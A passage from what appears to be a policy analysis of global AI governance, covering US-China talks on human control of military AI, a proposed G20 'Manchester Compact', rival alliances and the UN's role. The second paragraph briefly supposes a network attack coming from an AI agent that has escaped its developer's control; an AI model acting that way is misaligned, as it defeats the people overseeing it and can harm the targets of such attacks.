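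These talks cover the military subject that the UN Panel has to avoid. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included this. An unwritten agreement is hard to rely on, especially when "involved" could describe a person who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine.

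A channel for incidents could be more useful, because each side could use it to find out whether a strange attack on its networks was deliberate or came from an agent that had escaped its developer's control. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in contains much of the background that officials using the channel would need. But they are not obliged to read it, and other countries affected by the same incident would not have access to the channel.

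Britain's proposal falls between the two extremes. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, as well as the EU and the African Union, so the compact could include most of the countries that build AI and some that mainly use it. G20 agreements are political promises, and the group works by consensus, so the United States could weaken or block the text.

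The timing could help, because the UN Panel's next report is due in May and the G20's leaders usually meet late in the year. Britain could ask the panel, or Bengio's other team, what disclosure and independent checks can achieve with present methods. It would be better to ask before negotiating the compact, since both assessments have found that nobody can yet guarantee the human control Burnham wants.

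China and the United States are also building their own groups. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has no Western members and few African ones, and participants in the July discussion called it more an exercise in optics than a clear commitment. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Thirty-four other countries joined it in June in a statement favouring growth. Neither group is set up to examine whether its leader's AI models are safe.

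### Should the UN be the place?

The American objection goes beyond the vote on the panel's members. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. No American spoke at the June briefing. The objection is part of a wider retreat from international agreements and bodies. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention, the IPCC and IPBES.

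The American fear of control had some basis, even though the UN Panel has no power to regulate. Scientific assessments have led to binding rules before, most clearly on ozone, and a government that opposes such rules has reason to object early. The 24 June draft would have taken the Dialogue towards an Assembly resolution on AI governance within about two years. Little of this remained in the later drafts, so the fear now looks exaggerated.

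Another argument against the UN is practical. Most of its 193 members do not build advanced AI, and a rule that pleases them all may be too weak to make anyone safer or too rigid for a technology that changes every few months. Two governments that control most of the computing power could agree on something useful quickly. On this view, the Assembly complicates an already difficult problem by adding a long list of other demands, from technology transfer to finance.

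The case for universal membership starts with the countries that the alternatives leave out. The Advisory Body looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly developing countries, belonged to none. Morocco's delegate told the Assembly in June that without common action the rules will be decided in "closed circles". Brazil wanted the UN to help ensure that technical standards favour interoperability and broad access, which it called an economic necessity for developing countries.

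Including countries that have no advanced AI industry is practical as well as fair, because they are more likely to help enforce rules they helped write. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and criminals can run scams or attacks from a country that has no AI law and has never attended a summit. Governments need these countries' cooperation if they want incidents reported everywhere or want to stop people selling sexual deepfakes from abroad.

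The best forum therefore depends on the problem. Limits on the most powerful models, and anything to do with weapons, will need an agreement between the United States and China, and for now the UN can do little to bring it about. Incident reporting, child protection, languages and access all need broad membership, and the Dialogue is a reasonable place to work on them. One participant in the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, rather than try to replace them. Those institutions have not agreed to follow the UN's lead, but they could at least work from the same evidence.

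Many governments already treat the forums as complementary. Costa Rica helped write the resolution that created the UN Panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva meeting. Both countries had joined America's Pax Silica less than two weeks before the meeting opened.
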